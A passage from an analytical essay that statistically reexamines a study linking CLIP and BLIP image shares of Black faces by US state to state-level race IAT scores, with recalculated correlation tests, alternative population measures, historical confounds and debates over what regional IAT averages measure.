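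Retraining a model on selected pictures would be a stronger test. Without the sports pictures, the share of Jefferson's captioned pictures that show Black people would fall from 42 to 36 percent (270 of the remaining 750). A model trained on the remaining pictures should associate the state less with Black faces, although neither its residents nor its reputation would have changed. If the association stayed the same, that would count against the caption view.

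The view also predicts that training on more pictures of the same kind would raise a model's correlation with the census only up to a limit, which is 0.86 in the invented example. Testing this would require a series of models trained on larger and larger samples from one source, and SLIP and CLIP do not form such a series.

Researchers could test another prediction without retraining. If image shares depend on the mixture of pictures, a phrase about a family at home in Jefferson should favor the everyday pictures and bring the Black image share closer to 30 percent. A phrase about an athlete from Jefferson should raise the Black image share. But athletes may be more likely to be Black in any state, so the test would have to compare the change in Jefferson with the change in Lincoln.

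Outsiders can't count the pictures behind CLIP's image shares because OpenAI keeps its data private. LAION is more accessible, but it consists of links rather than stored pictures, and the links gradually stop working. The copy downloaded for the LAION audit in September 2022 was already missing about 9 percent of the pairs.

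## Whether the IAT correlation is stronger than the census one

Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that a state's reputation affects its White residents' bias. They rely heavily on three correlations with White test takers' scores: 0.64 for CLIP's Black image shares, 0.69 for BLIP's and 0.60 for the Black census share. They describe the models' correlations as stronger than the census one, but they didn't test whether differences of 0.04 and 0.09 are larger than chance would produce across 51 places.

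García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, notes that psychologists usually test whether each correlation differs from zero, then judge the differences between correlations by eye instead of testing them. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, a paper about free software for comparing correlations, warn that even a significant correlation and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly. In the state experiment, all three correlations are clearly above zero, but that doesn't show whether any is larger than another.

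### Williams's test for two correlations that share a variable

The census correlation and the image-share correlation use the same bias scores. If chance pushed up the average score in Mississippi, both correlations would tend to rise. A test designed for two separate groups of states would ignore this overlap. Williams's test, which dates from 1959, takes it into account:

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[ (n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / (2R + r̄² × (n − 3)/(n − 1) × (1 − r₁₂)³) ]

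R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

Here r₁ is the correlation between image share and bias score, r₂ is the correlation between census share and bias score, and r₁₂ is the correlation between image share and census share. r̄ is the average of r₁ and r₂, and n is the number of places. R would be zero if one of the three variables could be calculated exactly from the other two.

The coefficients in the 2022 paper are enough to run the test, assuming the IAT data cover all 51 places. For CLIP, R = 1 − 0.64² − 0.60² − 0.90² + 2 × 0.64 × 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 0.112. The numerator of the fraction is 48 × 1.90 = 91.2 and the denominator is about 0.224, so the square root is about 20.2. Multiplying by the difference of 0.04 gives t ≈ 0.81. The table shows the same calculation for BLIP and a 95 percent confidence interval for each difference. The results below the third row do not appear in the paper.

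| | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Image share and bias score (r₁) | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Census share and bias score (r₂) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Image share and census share (r₁₂) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| R | 0.112 | 0.254 |
| Williams's t (48 degrees of freedom) | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| p | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 95% interval for r₁ − r₂ | −0.07 to 0.16 | −0.07 to 0.27 |

Neither difference is significant. If the census and CLIP tracked the bias scores equally well, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.04 in either direction about 42 percent of the time. The test doesn't show that the correlations are equal, because the intervals also allow for a sizable advantage for either model, and 51 places are too few to distinguish a small advantage from none.

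The test is more sensitive when the two predictors resemble each other, because they then share most of their chance errors. CLIP's correlation with the bias scores would have had to reach about 0.69 to differ significantly from its correlation of 0.60 with the census figures, while BLIP's would have had to reach about 0.75. In an example by Diedenhofen and Musch, which uses invented data for 291 people, intelligence scores correlate at 0.32 with a logic test and 0.10 with a general knowledge test. That gap is significant (p = 0.006), but it is more than twice as large as BLIP's and is based on almost six times as many cases.

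Williams's test assumes that the variables follow bell curves, but Black census shares don't, because most states have low shares and a few have high ones. García‐Pérez compared ten tests of this kind in simulations and found that none of the acceptable ones was reliable under every departure from a bell curve that the study tried. The p-values are therefore approximate, but 0.42 and 0.26 would have to be far off for either result to be significant.

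### What a noisy copy of the census would look like

This result doesn't rule out the stereotype view. Its defenders need only show that image shares contain some information about bias that census shares lack, which can be true even if image shares don't predict bias better than census shares do.

Suppose a model had learned only each state's Black census share and reproduced those shares with random errors. Because the errors would be unrelated to the bias scores, the model's correlation with those scores would, on average, equal the census's correlation with them multiplied by the model's correlation with the census. That predicts 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 for CLIP and 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 for BLIP, but the actual correlations are higher, at 0.64 and 0.69. BLIP also matches the bias scores better than CLIP does, although its weaker correlation with the census predicts the opposite.

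A partial correlation puts a number on the excess. To calculate it for CLIP, fit a straight line that predicts image share from census share and another that predicts bias score from census share. Then correlate the two sets of errors. A positive result means that where CLIP returns more Black faces than the census line predicts, White test takers also tend to have higher scores than the census predicts. The three published correlations are enough to calculate it:

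partial r = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₁₂²)]

For CLIP, this is (0.64 − 0.54) / √(0.64 × 0.19), or about 0.29.

| | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correlation for a noisy copy | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Reported correlation | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Image share and bias score, with census share held constant | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Census share and bias score, with image share held constant | 0.07 | 0.23 |
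| Variation in bias scores explained by census share alone (%) | 36 | 36 |
| Variation explained by census share and image share together (%) | 41 | 50 |

BLIP's partial correlation of 0.47 would be very unlikely if its image shares were only a noisy copy of the census shares (p < 0.001). CLIP's result is borderline. Its partial correlation is 0.29 (p = 0.04) using the coefficient of 0.64 in the body of the paper, but 0.26 (p = 0.07) using the 0.63 in the abstract. Once a model's image share is known, the census share adds little to predicting IAT scores, especially for CLIP.

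BLIP's partial correlation is clearly above zero even though its correlation isn't significantly higher than the census's. These results are compatible because Williams's t tests whether the two correlations differ, while the partial correlation measures how BLIP's image shares relate to the bias scores once census shares are controlled for. For example, a model's image shares might correlate with the bias scores at 0.60, as census shares do, and with census shares at 0.70. Williams's t would be zero because the two correlations are equal. But if the image shares were only a noisy copy of the census shares, they would correlate with the bias scores at just 0.42. Because 0.60 is higher than that, the partial correlation would be 0.32 and significant (p = 0.03). The model and the census would predict the scores equally well, and each would contain information about them that the other lacked.

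The result is different for Black test takers. Wolfe and Caliskan didn't report how these test takers' scores correlate with the census, but the noisy-copy formula gives the value that correlation would need to have. Dividing CLIP's −0.55 by 0.90 gives −0.61, and dividing BLIP's −0.41 by 0.70 gives −0.59. These values are almost equal, as they should be if both models were noisy copies. For White test takers, the same division gives 0.71 and 0.99, which differ from each other and from the reported 0.60. The match for Black test takers could be chance, but the contrast fits Wolfe and Caliskan's explanation fairly well, since they attribute only White residents' bias to prototypicality threat.

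BLIP's partial correlation is therefore the strongest statistical evidence for the stereotype view, although Wolfe and Caliskan emphasized the simpler comparison. But it only removes the straight-line relation with one census figure, the Black share of the population. What remains could be a stereotype or other information about the population that this figure doesn't capture.

### Population figures on a logarithmic scale

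A different population measure matches White test takers' scores better than either model does. Rae's dissertation, *From Kids to Counties* (2016), includes a study with the psychologists Anna-Kaisa Newheiser and Kristina Olson that used 893,387 race IATs from 2008 to 2012. Their measure was the logarithm of the number of Black residents per 100 White residents in each state. Across the 50 states, without the District of Columbia, it correlated at 0.83 with White test takers' scores and at −0.76 with Black test takers' scores. For both groups, higher scores are again more pro-White.

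On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 2 Black residents per 100 White residents counts as much as going from 30 to 60, because both double the ratio. In an earlier thesis, which found a correlation of 0.84 for White test takers, Rae explains that the ratio was very small in states with few Black residents. It ranged from 0.47 to 62.3 per 100, with a median of 9.28. On an ordinary scale, half the states would fall in the bottom seventh of the range.

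The choice of scale matters if the relationship is curved. In Rae's data, the fitted line rises by 0.018 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the ratio, or about 0.012 each time the ratio doubles. The table applies that slope to six states, using an invented starting score and invented image shares. The states are also invented and, for simplicity, have only Black and White residents. Their ratios are the evenly spaced marks on the axis of Rae's chart.

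| State | Black residents per 100 White residents | Census share (%) | Image share (%) | White test takers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.47 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.355 |
| G | 1.24 | 1.2 | 23 | 0.373 |
| H | 3.31 | 3.2 | 31 | 0.390 |
| I | 8.8 | 8.1 | 39 | 0.408 |
| J | 23.4 | 19.0 | 47 | 0.425 |
| K | 62.3 | 38.4 | 55 | 0.443 |

The scores and the image shares both depend only on the population. The scores correlate with census share at 0.90 rather than 1 because the relationship is curved, and correlation measures how well a straight line fits. The image shares rise by the same amount each time the ratio is multiplied by a given factor, so they correlate with the scores at 1.00 and with census share at 0.90. By the reasoning in the 2022 paper, this model would track bias better than the census does. Its partial correlation would be almost exactly 1, even though it has learned nothing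 about stereotypes.

CLIP's image shares could plausibly have this shape. In its training formula, equal steps in similarity multiply the probability of a match by equal amounts, so a rise in the Black share from 2 to 4 percent might affect the model about as much as a rise from 15 to 30 percent. Ranking the portraits distorts the shares further, so the only way to find the actual shape is to plot them against the census, which requires the counts for each state.

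The noisy-copy formula also gives the correlation with Rae's measure that each model would need to account for its results. If an image share correlated with the logarithm of the ratio at 0.77, its expected correlation with the bias scores would be 0.77 × 0.83 = 0.64, which is CLIP's figure. BLIP would need a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm. CLIP's 0.77 seems attainable, since its correlation with ordinary census shares is already 0.90. BLIP's 0.83 would be well above its 0.70 correlation with those shares, so a curve alone is a less convincing explanation for BLIP. This calculation mixes results from two sets of IAT data, and nobody has reported the models' actual correlations with the logarithm.

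Rae also gives a reason not to put too much weight on the curve, reporting in a footnote that untransformed ratios "yielded the same pattern," but without giving the coefficient. The same pattern presumably means a clear positive correlation, which could still be well below 0.83. But if the correlation was close to 0.83 without the transformation, the curve would explain little of the gap between Rae's result and the 0.60 in the 2022 paper, and the gap would have to come from other differences between the studies.

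Rae's measure compares the number of Black residents with the number of White residents, while the Black census share compares it with the whole population. Rae also examined the ratio of residents who were neither Black nor White to White residents. White test takers' scores were lower in states where this ratio was higher, with the Black-to-White ratio and several other state characteristics held constant (β = −0.36, the change in scores, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation increase in the ratio). Without these controls, the correlation was weaker (−0.24) and not significant.

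Black image shares could contain the same information, because the four groups have 108 places divided among them. If two states are each 12 percent Black but one also has a large Latina/o population, a model that had learned both facts would probably return more Latina/o faces for that state, leaving fewer places for Black ones. The Black image share would then be lower in the state where Rae's results predict lower bias scores, while the Black census share would be the same in both. Wolfe and Caliskan could have used their data to calculate a partial correlation that held all four census shares constant, which would have removed at least the linear part of this advantage.

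The method of analysis can also change a correlation by as much as BLIP's lead over the census, which is 0.09. Rae's thesis repeated the calculation for White test takers with each state weighted by its number of IATs, which ranged from 1,271 to 76,077, and the coefficient rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

### What one unusual place can do

The District of Columbia is a city, and about 46 percent of its population was Black in 2019. The average for the 50 states was about 11 percent, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so the District was almost four standard deviations above the average. A point that far out has a large effect on a straight-line correlation, because each place's contribution depends on its distance from the average.

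Suppose the state bias scores average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.03, roughly as in Rae's data, and correlate at 0.78 with the 50 states' Black census shares. Adding the District with an invented score of 0.36 would lower the correlation to 0.60, the figure in the 2022 paper. The correlation falls because the trend in the other states predicts a very high score for a place with so many Black residents, and 0.36 is below average. A low score wouldn't be surprising, since the District's White residents include many highly educated people who moved there for work, but the 2022 paper doesn't give the actual score.

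An error on the District alone could make a model correlate more strongly with the bias scores than the census does. A model's image shares could match the census perfectly in all 50 states but put the District at the national average, perhaps because captions that mention Washington, D.C. often accompany pictures of politicians and tourists. That model would still correlate with the census at 0.89, and its correlation with the bias scores would be 0.77, compared with 0.60 for the census itself. Its lead of 0.17 would be nearly twice as large as BLIP's, and none of it would come from stereotypes about the states.

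This may not be what happened, because the result depends on the invented score. If CLIP and BLIP gave the District very high Black image shares, as the census would suggest, an unusually low bias score would have reduced their correlations too. Repeating the calculation without the District would settle the question. So would using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank. The District would then be only one place above Mississippi, and a relationship that always rises would have a rank correlation of 1 even if it was curved.

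### The census of 1860

Even if image shares do contain more information about bias than current census figures do, that information could come from a state's history. *Historical roots of implicit bias in slavery* (Payne, Vuletich and Brown-Iannuzzi, 2019) compared IAT scores from 2002 to 2016 with the proportion of each state's population that was enslaved according to the 1860 census. The scores came from more than 2.5 million respondents. Across the 42 states with both kinds of data, the enslaved share correlated at 0.64 with White test takers' scores and −0.59 with Black test takers' scores.

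These correlations are very close to CLIP's. The table sets them beside other state-level results:

| Measure | Places | White test takers (r) | Black test takers (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's Black image share | 51 | 0.64 | −0.55 |
| BLIP's Black image share | 51 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| Black census share, 2019 | 51 | 0.60 | not reported |
| Black-to-White ratio, logarithm (Rae) | 50 | 0.83 | −0.76 |
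| Enslaved share, 1860 (Payne and colleagues) | 42 | 0.64 | −0.59 |
| Black share of people in poverty (Payne and colleagues) | 42 | 0.78 | −0.65 |

The studies cover different states and years, so small differences between rows mean little. But an 1860 count of enslaved people correlates with White test takers' bias scores as strongly as CLIP does, even though it can't contain stereotypes that Americans hold today. The Black share of people living in poverty correlates with those scores more strongly than either model does. So a high correlation with the bias scores is weak evidence that a measure contains national stereotypes.

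Payne and colleagues suggest that slavery led to present-day bias through the inequalities that followed it. Places that had depended on slavery had more reason to justify it and to resist equality afterwards. Southern states restricted Black citizens' movement and property rights after the war, and later segregated schools, housing and public facilities by law. Differences in poverty and in children's chances of moving up the income scale remain, and Payne and colleagues think these still prompt racial associations. The enslaved share didn't predict White test takers' scores on an IAT about body weight, so it doesn't simply track a tendency to score higher on IATs in general.

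Slavery also largely determined where Black Americans lived for generations, and a state's past can shape its captioned pictures, as with Jefferson's civil rights photographs. History could therefore be a common cause that raises a state's Black census share, its Black image share and its White residents' bias scores without any of the three affecting the others. If history left more traces in captioned pictures than in current population figures, image shares would correlate positively with bias scores after controlling for census share, even if the captions contained no stereotypes.

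State averages can't separate the history of slavery from the current population, because the two are nearly the same variable. Payne and colleagues found that the enslaved share in 1860 correlated with states' Black population shares at between 0.93 and 0.99 in every later census they examined, which leaves only about 2 to 14 percent of the variation in one unexplained by the other. With 42 states, that is too little to show which one matters, and Payne and colleagues didn't attempt the comparison at state level. In their county data, where the two measures differ more, White test takers' scores were linked to slavery and Black test takers' scores to the current population.

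The enslaved share doesn't fully account for the models' results either. Even if a model's results matched it perfectly, they would correlate with White test takers' scores at only 0.64, below BLIP's 0.69. A broader measure of a state's history might do better, and the figure for poverty shows that a higher correlation is possible. The South's history also doesn't fully explain the link between population and bias. When Rae left out the 11 former Confederate states, the coefficient for White test takers fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, though the remaining states included some, such as Kentucky and Maryland, where slavery was still legal when the Civil War began.

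Payne and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations can't establish causes, and later research shows that places with a history of racism don't always have higher bias scores. Primbs, Wienk and colleagues (2024), in *Legacies of Hate*, expected White test takers to score higher in counties where the Ku Klux Klan had local chapters between 1915 and 1940. Scores there were instead slightly lower, by about 0.005, and the result held across many versions of the analysis. Anyone claiming that history explains the models' match with bias would need to specify which part of history, and show that the same part affected the captions.

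### Neighboring states are not separate experiments

The p-values above assume that the 51 places are independent observations. But the neighboring states of Mississippi and Alabama share a history of slavery and segregation, television markets and many family ties. If some unmeasured feature of the region raises both the Black image share and the bias score in one state, it will probably do the same in the other. The second state then adds less evidence than an independent observation would.

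If every place appeared twice in the data, with the same three figures each time, there would be 102 rows but no new information. Every correlation would stay the same, including CLIP's partial correlation of 0.29, but the p-value for that correlation would fall from 0.04 to about 0.004. Neighboring states are similar but not exact copies, so they lower the p-value in the same way, though by less.

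Primbs and colleagues show that accounting for similarities between neighboring counties can change a result substantially. In an ordinary regression across counties, higher implicit bias was associated with less White supremacist activity today, with a coefficient of −16.5 (p < 0.001). They then applied Moran's test, which checks whether the regression's errors are similar in nearby places, and found strong clustering. A spatial lag model, which uses activity in neighboring counties to help predict a county's own, shrank the coefficient to −11.4. A spatial error model, which allows for similar errors in neighboring counties, shrank it to −7.2, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.07). Some of their other results barely changed with these corrections.

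Nobody has published such a correction for the state experiment, but we can calculate how much dependence each result could withstand. If the 51 places contained only as much information as 25 independent ones, CLIP's partial correlation would be far from significant (p ≈ 0.17), but BLIP's would still be significant (p ≈ 0.02). BLIP's would stop being significant only if the places were equivalent to about 18 independent observations or fewer. The differences that were not significant under Williams's test would look even less certain.

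## What a state's average IAT score measures

Wolfe and Caliskan used White test takers' scores to argue that the models had captured national associations between race and place. But the race IAT measures attitudes toward Black and White people, so using it as evidence of how Americans view a state such as Mississippi requires an argument.

### Liking a group, stereotyping it and linking it to a place

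Researchers can ask at least four different questions about what people associate with a racial group:

| Association | What the test would pair | Existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Black and White faces with good and bad words | Race IAT |
| Stereotype about a group | Black and White faces with weapons and harmless objects | Project Implicit's weapons IAT |
| National identity | Asian American and White faces with "foreign" and "American" | Project Implicit's Asian American IAT |
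| Image of a place | Black and White faces with the names of states | None on Project Implicit's list |

Someone can have one of these associations without the others. A historian of the blues may strongly associate Mississippi with Black people and still score near zero on the race IAT. A person in Idaho may have a strongly pro-White score without associating Mississippi with any racial group.

A state's scores also come only from its own residents. Even if every American pictured Mississippi the same way, its White residents could score high or low.

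Wolfe and Caliskan suggested that a state's image affects its residents' bias, and the race IAT is a reasonable measure of that effect. They could reply that they never treated the IAT as a measure of the image itself. But the correlation then supports the idea that the models contain the image only if such images do raise bias, which nobody has shown independently.

The Asian American test, which Ratliff lists among Project Implicit's IATs, would match the claim about American identity more closely and might give a correlation in the opposite direction. According to *Regional Intergroup Bias*, a review by Calanchini, Hehman and colleagues (2022), people see Asian Americans as less American in metropolitan areas where fewer of them live. If the same is true of states, those with high Asian image shares would have lower scores on this test, whereas states with high Black image shares have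 higher scores on the race IAT.

### Who takes the test

*Establishing Construct Validity Evidence for Regional Measures* (Hehman, Calanchini and colleagues, 2019) analyzed tests that 1,461,861 White and 272,088 Black Americans took on Project Implicit's website between 2002 and 2015. The test takers' median age was 23, compared with 38 for the country, and 59 percent were female. According to *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse* (Stier, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024), visitors to the site tend to be more educated than the population and probably show less bias.

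Differences between states in who volunteers could distort the state-level correlations. In one state most test takers might be students whose professor assigned the test, and in another they might be employees on a training course. If the volunteers were unusual in the same way everywhere, the correlations wouldn't change.

The racial mix of test takers does follow the local population, with a correlation of 0.91 across regions. As Hehman and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the percentages match, which is the same limitation that applies to image shares. They therefore also compared the state averages with data from people who hadn't volunteered for the test:

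| Measure for each state | White test takers' IAT scores (r) | White test takers' self-reported bias (r) | Black test takers' IAT scores (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches for a racial slur, 2004–2007 | 0.80 | 0.69 | −0.48 |
| White people's view that race gets too much attention, 2016 | 0.37 | 0.48 | −0.34 |
| Birth rate, 2017 | −0.11* | 0.17* | −0.23* |

\* The 95 percent confidence interval includes zero.

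The search data are good evidence that the scores reflect something about race in each state, since people weren't searching as part of a psychology study. The correlation of 0.80 is also higher than either model's. The second row comes from a nationally representative survey by the Pew Research Center. Its correlations are lower, perhaps because a national survey reaches few White people in small states. Hehman and colleagues included birth rates because they should have no connection with racial bias, and found none.

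But comparing the scores with only one unrelated measure is a lenient test. In *Using Environmental Features to Maximize Prediction of Regional Intergroup Bias*, Hehman, Ofosu and Calanchini (2021) searched 813 characteristics of 338 urban areas for predictors of bias, leaving out any that bias might have caused. White test takers had higher race IAT scores in areas with more premature deaths, hotter weather and fewer mental health providers. The rate of premature death also predicted stronger preferences for straight people over gay people and for young people over old people. Many characteristics that distinguish the Deep South from New England would probably correlate with the race scores, so a model's image shares could correlate with them for reasons that have little to do with a state's racial reputation.

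### Small differences between states

Suppose state averages for White test takers range from 0.35 to 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.40. Differences between states would then account for roughly half a percent of the variation among individuals, since (0.03 / 0.40)² ≈ 0.0056. A randomly chosen White test taker from the highest state would score higher than one from the lowest state about 57 percent of the time.

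CLIP's correlation of 0.64 means that its Black image shares account for about 41 percent of the variation between state averages. On the same assumptions, differences between states make up half a percent of the variation between people. CLIP's image shares therefore account for less than a quarter of one percent of that variation, and are almost no help in predicting an individual's score.

Small differences can still be real, and large samples can measure them precisely. Hehman and colleagues had an average of 28,664 White test takers per state, which would give a typical state average a standard error of only about 0.002. To check stability, they calculated a separate average for each year and correlated each year's averages with the next year's:

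| Unit | White test takers (r) | White sample cut to the size of the Black sample (r) | Black test takers (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Urban areas | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| States | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Only the state averages for White test takers came close to a reliability of 0.70, the usual acceptable minimum. The middle column shows that the averages for Black test takers are unstable mostly because there are fewer of them. Chaplin, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining relationships among regional economic conditions, cognitive control, and intergroup bias* that one state had only 8 Black test takers between 2014 and 2016. An average of 8 scores would have a standard error of about 0.14, several times the assumed standard deviation of 0.03 between states.

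Wolfe and Caliskan used eight years of data, which helps considerably. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over k years from the correlation r between single years:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 8, this gives a reliability of about 0.95 for White test takers and 0.62 for Black test takers, assuming that the true differences between states stayed the same and every year was equally reliable. Unreliable scores weaken a correlation, and dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability gives an estimate of its value without that noise. CLIP's correlation with White test takers' scores would rise only from 0.64 to 0.66, but its correlation with Black test takers' scores would go from −0.55 to about −0.70. CLIP may therefore match Black test takers' scores at least as well as White test takers'.

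Averaging by state also nearly removes the distinction between implicit and explicit bias. Hehman and colleagues measured explicit bias by asking people how warmly they felt toward each group on a scale from 0 to 10. Among White individuals, the answers correlated with IAT scores at only 0.22, but the state averages correlated at 0.85. When they assigned the test takers to states at random, the correlation between the averages fell to about zero (−0.10), so the agreement depends on where people live. Wolfe and Caliskan might have obtained similar results using answers to the warmth question instead of IAT scores.

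### A trait of residents or of their surroundings

In 2017, the psychologists Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed the bias-of-crowds model. They argued that an IAT score depends largely on which associations a person's surroundings bring to mind at that moment, so the average of many people's scores measures their surroundings better than a single score measures the person. They offered the model as an explanation for three puzzling findings. Individuals' scores change a lot from one test to the next, but regional averages are stable. Young children show about as much bias as adults, although their scores are just as unstable. And individual scores predict behavior weakly, whereas regional averages are strongly related to outcomes such as police killings.

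*The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (Connor and Evers, 2020) gives a simpler explanation, in which bias belongs to individuals and the IAT measures it with a lot of error. Averaging cancels much of that error, so if people in some places are slightly more biased than people in others, the averages will be stable and will predict outcomes well. Connor and Evers simulated such test takers and reproduced the pattern without including any separate effect of place.

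Payne's team and Connor and Evers analyzed the same data from 18 college campuses. Campus averages correlated at 0.72 between two tests, while individuals' scores correlated at only 0.25. When Payne's team randomly reassigned the students to campuses, the correlation between campus averages fell to about the individual level, so averaging alone can't create a stable difference between campuses. Connor and Evers then removed students with very high scores from campuses with high averages and students with very low scores from campuses with low averages. The campus averages became less stable, which they took as evidence that the stability came from individuals.

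Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, replied that this doesn't follow, because a person's score can be stable when their surroundings are. Suppose some students walk past a Confederate monument on their way to class every day, and it brings negative associations to mind. They will tend to have higher scores on both tests, and removing them will also remove part of the campus's effect.

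Connor and Evers applied the same reasoning to days of the week. Average scores were highest on Sunday and lowest on Friday, and the daily averages had a retest correlation of 0.95. But the day of the week accounted for only 0.01 percent of the variation in individual scores, compared with 6 percent for a person's own earlier score. They thought it would be absurd to conclude that bias is mainly a property of days of the week. Payne and colleagues answered that even a tiny difference could matter across a whole country if it predicted when discrimination happened.

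By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed that both people and places vary and that averaging reduces error. Connor and Evers seem right that we can't tell from a high correlation between averages whether places or people produced it. Payne and colleagues also seem right that an average can still be a useful measure of a place, just as average exam results can help compare schools.

Evidence from migration doesn't clearly favor the individual view. Jin, Calanchini and Ratliff (2025), in *County-to-county migration is associated with county-level racial bias*, found that counties whose new residents came from more biased counties had higher bias afterward, even after controlling for the county's earlier bias. But they didn't test the people who moved, and instead assigned each mover the average score of the county they had left. A county's average for a single year is also very unreliable,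 so controlling for it only partly accounts for the county's existing bias. If people mostly move between similar counties, the averages of the places they left could predict a county's later score even if nobody brought any bias with them.

If the scores describe residents, Wolfe and Caliskan can conclude from the correlation that White people are more biased in the states that the image-text models associate with Black people. If the scores mainly describe surroundings, the image-text models may instead be reflecting features such as segregated neighborhoods, monuments and local news. Photographers can capture all of these, so the bias-of-crowds model fits the caption view at least as well as it fits the stereotype view. Under either interpretation, a state's score doesn't measure what outsiders think of it.

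### States and cities point in opposite directions

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between individuals, or between groups of another size. For example, Rae found that White test takers score higher on the IAT in states with more Black residents. But Stier and colleagues, using about 2.7 million tests from 2010 to 2020, found lower bias in cities that were larger, more diverse and less segregated.

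Their model treats bias as a cost that falls with practice. The more often people deal with members of other groups, the easier they find it to process unfamiliar faces, with each additional contact helping less than the one before. For a city with two groups, the predicted bias is

b ∝ N^(−δα) × [p(1 − p)]^(−α) × (segregation term)

Here N is the city's population, p is one group's share of it, δ is the rate at which social contacts increase with city size, and α is the speed of learning. The product p(1 − p) is largest when the groups are equal in size, which is when chance meetings between them are most common. In theory δ is about 1/6, so doubling a city's population gives each resident about 12 percent more contacts.

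The estimated coefficients imply that doubling a city's population is associated with about 3 percent less bias, and going from a 90–10 split between two groups to a 70–30 split with about 16 percent less. In the data from 2015 to 2020, size, diversity and segregation together typically accounted for about a third of the variation in bias between cities. Stier and colleagues note that these results don't directly confirm that contact is the cause.

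An invented example shows how states and cities can give opposite results. Each state has three cities of equal size, and the scores are averages for White test takers:

| | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State P: Black share (%) | 5 | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| State P: average score | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| State Q: Black share (%) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| State Q: average score | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

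State Q has more Black residents and a higher score than state P. But within each state, cities with more Black residents have lower scores, and the correlation between the two across all six cities is −0.77. Something else about state Q, such as its history, raises the scores in all its cities.

The reversal between the state and city results may be less clear than it appears. The city averages seem to include test takers of every race, and Black test takers' lower scores would bring down the average in diverse cities. The relationship with diversity remained after controlling for each person's race, but it was significant only in the data after 2015. The city study's measure of diversity also differs from the Black share of the population. Rae found lower scores in states with more residents who were neither Black nor White, so large Latina/o and Asian populations might explain part of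 the difference.

The reversal is still a problem for the prototypicality threat explanation, which is about how individual White people think. A correlation between states can't show that the White residents who see their state as Black are the ones with higher scores. Rae later surveyed 35,000 people about their contact with other racial groups. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, White people's attitudes toward Black people had little to do with the diversity of their state or county and more to do with their own friendships and romantic relationships.

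### Separating racial evaluation from control

A D score also depends on abilities that have nothing to do with race, such as switching between rules and stopping a wrong response in time. Chaplin and colleagues tried to separate these abilities from racial evaluations in 2.9 million tests from 2005 to 2019. They used the process dissociation procedure, a mathematical model that works from people's errors instead of their speed. It assumes that a person either controls the response and gets it right, with probability C, or falls back on an automatic tendency, which favors "good" with probability A:

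P(correct when Black faces share a key with good words) = C + (1 − C) × A

P(correct when Black faces share a key with bad words) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − A)

For White test takers from 2005 to 2007, C was 0.88 and A for Black faces was 0.42, slightly below the neutral value of 0.50. With these values, the formulas predict errors on about 7 percent of Black faces in the first arrangement and 5 percent in the second. If C rose to 0.94 and A stayed the same, the error rates would be about 3.5 and 2.5 percent, so the gap would halve with no change in racial evaluation. A state's White residents could therefore appear more biased partly because they have less control over their responses on the test.

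Chaplin and colleagues found that both components were related to state demographics after accounting for economic conditions, age and education. White test takers evaluated Black people more negatively in states with more Black residents in four of the five three-year periods, and had weaker control in those states in the three most recent periods. The first result suggests that control doesn't fully explain the link between population and bias, and the second suggests that it may contribute. Control was also weaker in states with more White residents, which Chaplin and colleagues couldn't readily explain. Each regression used 12 predictors for 51 places, so the individual estimates are fragile, although the researchers relied only on results that appeared in at least three periods.

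The method also separates evaluations of White people from evaluations of Black people, which the race IAT combines. White test takers' evaluations of White faces were well above neutral, at 0.71 to 0.76, while their evaluations of Black faces were only moderately below it, at 0.37 to 0.43. Much of what the IAT records as bias against Black people may therefore be a preference for White people. Nobody has tested whether the models' image shares follow evaluations of Black people, those of White people, or control.

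### Critics and defenders of the test

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues in *Why You Should Not Trust Your Project Implicit Feedback*, on the blog Replication Index, that the test is too imprecise to tell individuals anything useful. A realistic margin of error around one person's score would often include a preference in the opposite direction. This imprecision matters little for averages over thousands of people.

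However, averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. In a manuscript on the same blog, Schimmack and Alicia Howard suggest that the race IAT brings to mind negative stereotypes from the wider culture, which push everyone's score in a pro-White direction. The test would then exaggerate White people's preference for their own group and hide Black people's positive feelings about theirs. In Schimmack and Howard's analysis of several implicit measures, Black participants had positive attitudes toward Black people, but these were unrelated to their race IAT scores. If that is right, the state averages for Black test takers may not measure attitudes at all.

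This criticism could help the stereotype view, since a test that picks up cultural stereotypes is closer to the kind of measure needed to test that view. But stereotypes shared by the whole country would raise every state's scores by about the same amount, leaving the correlations unchanged. They would affect the correlations only if they came to mind more easily in some states than in others. Even then, they would be stereotypes about Black people rather than about a state such as Mississippi.

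Schimmack also argues that the IAT adds little to asking people directly. The correlation between IAT scores and self-reports rises from about 0.2 to 0.8 after correction for measurement error. State averages of the two measures correlate at 0.85, which is consistent with this argument.

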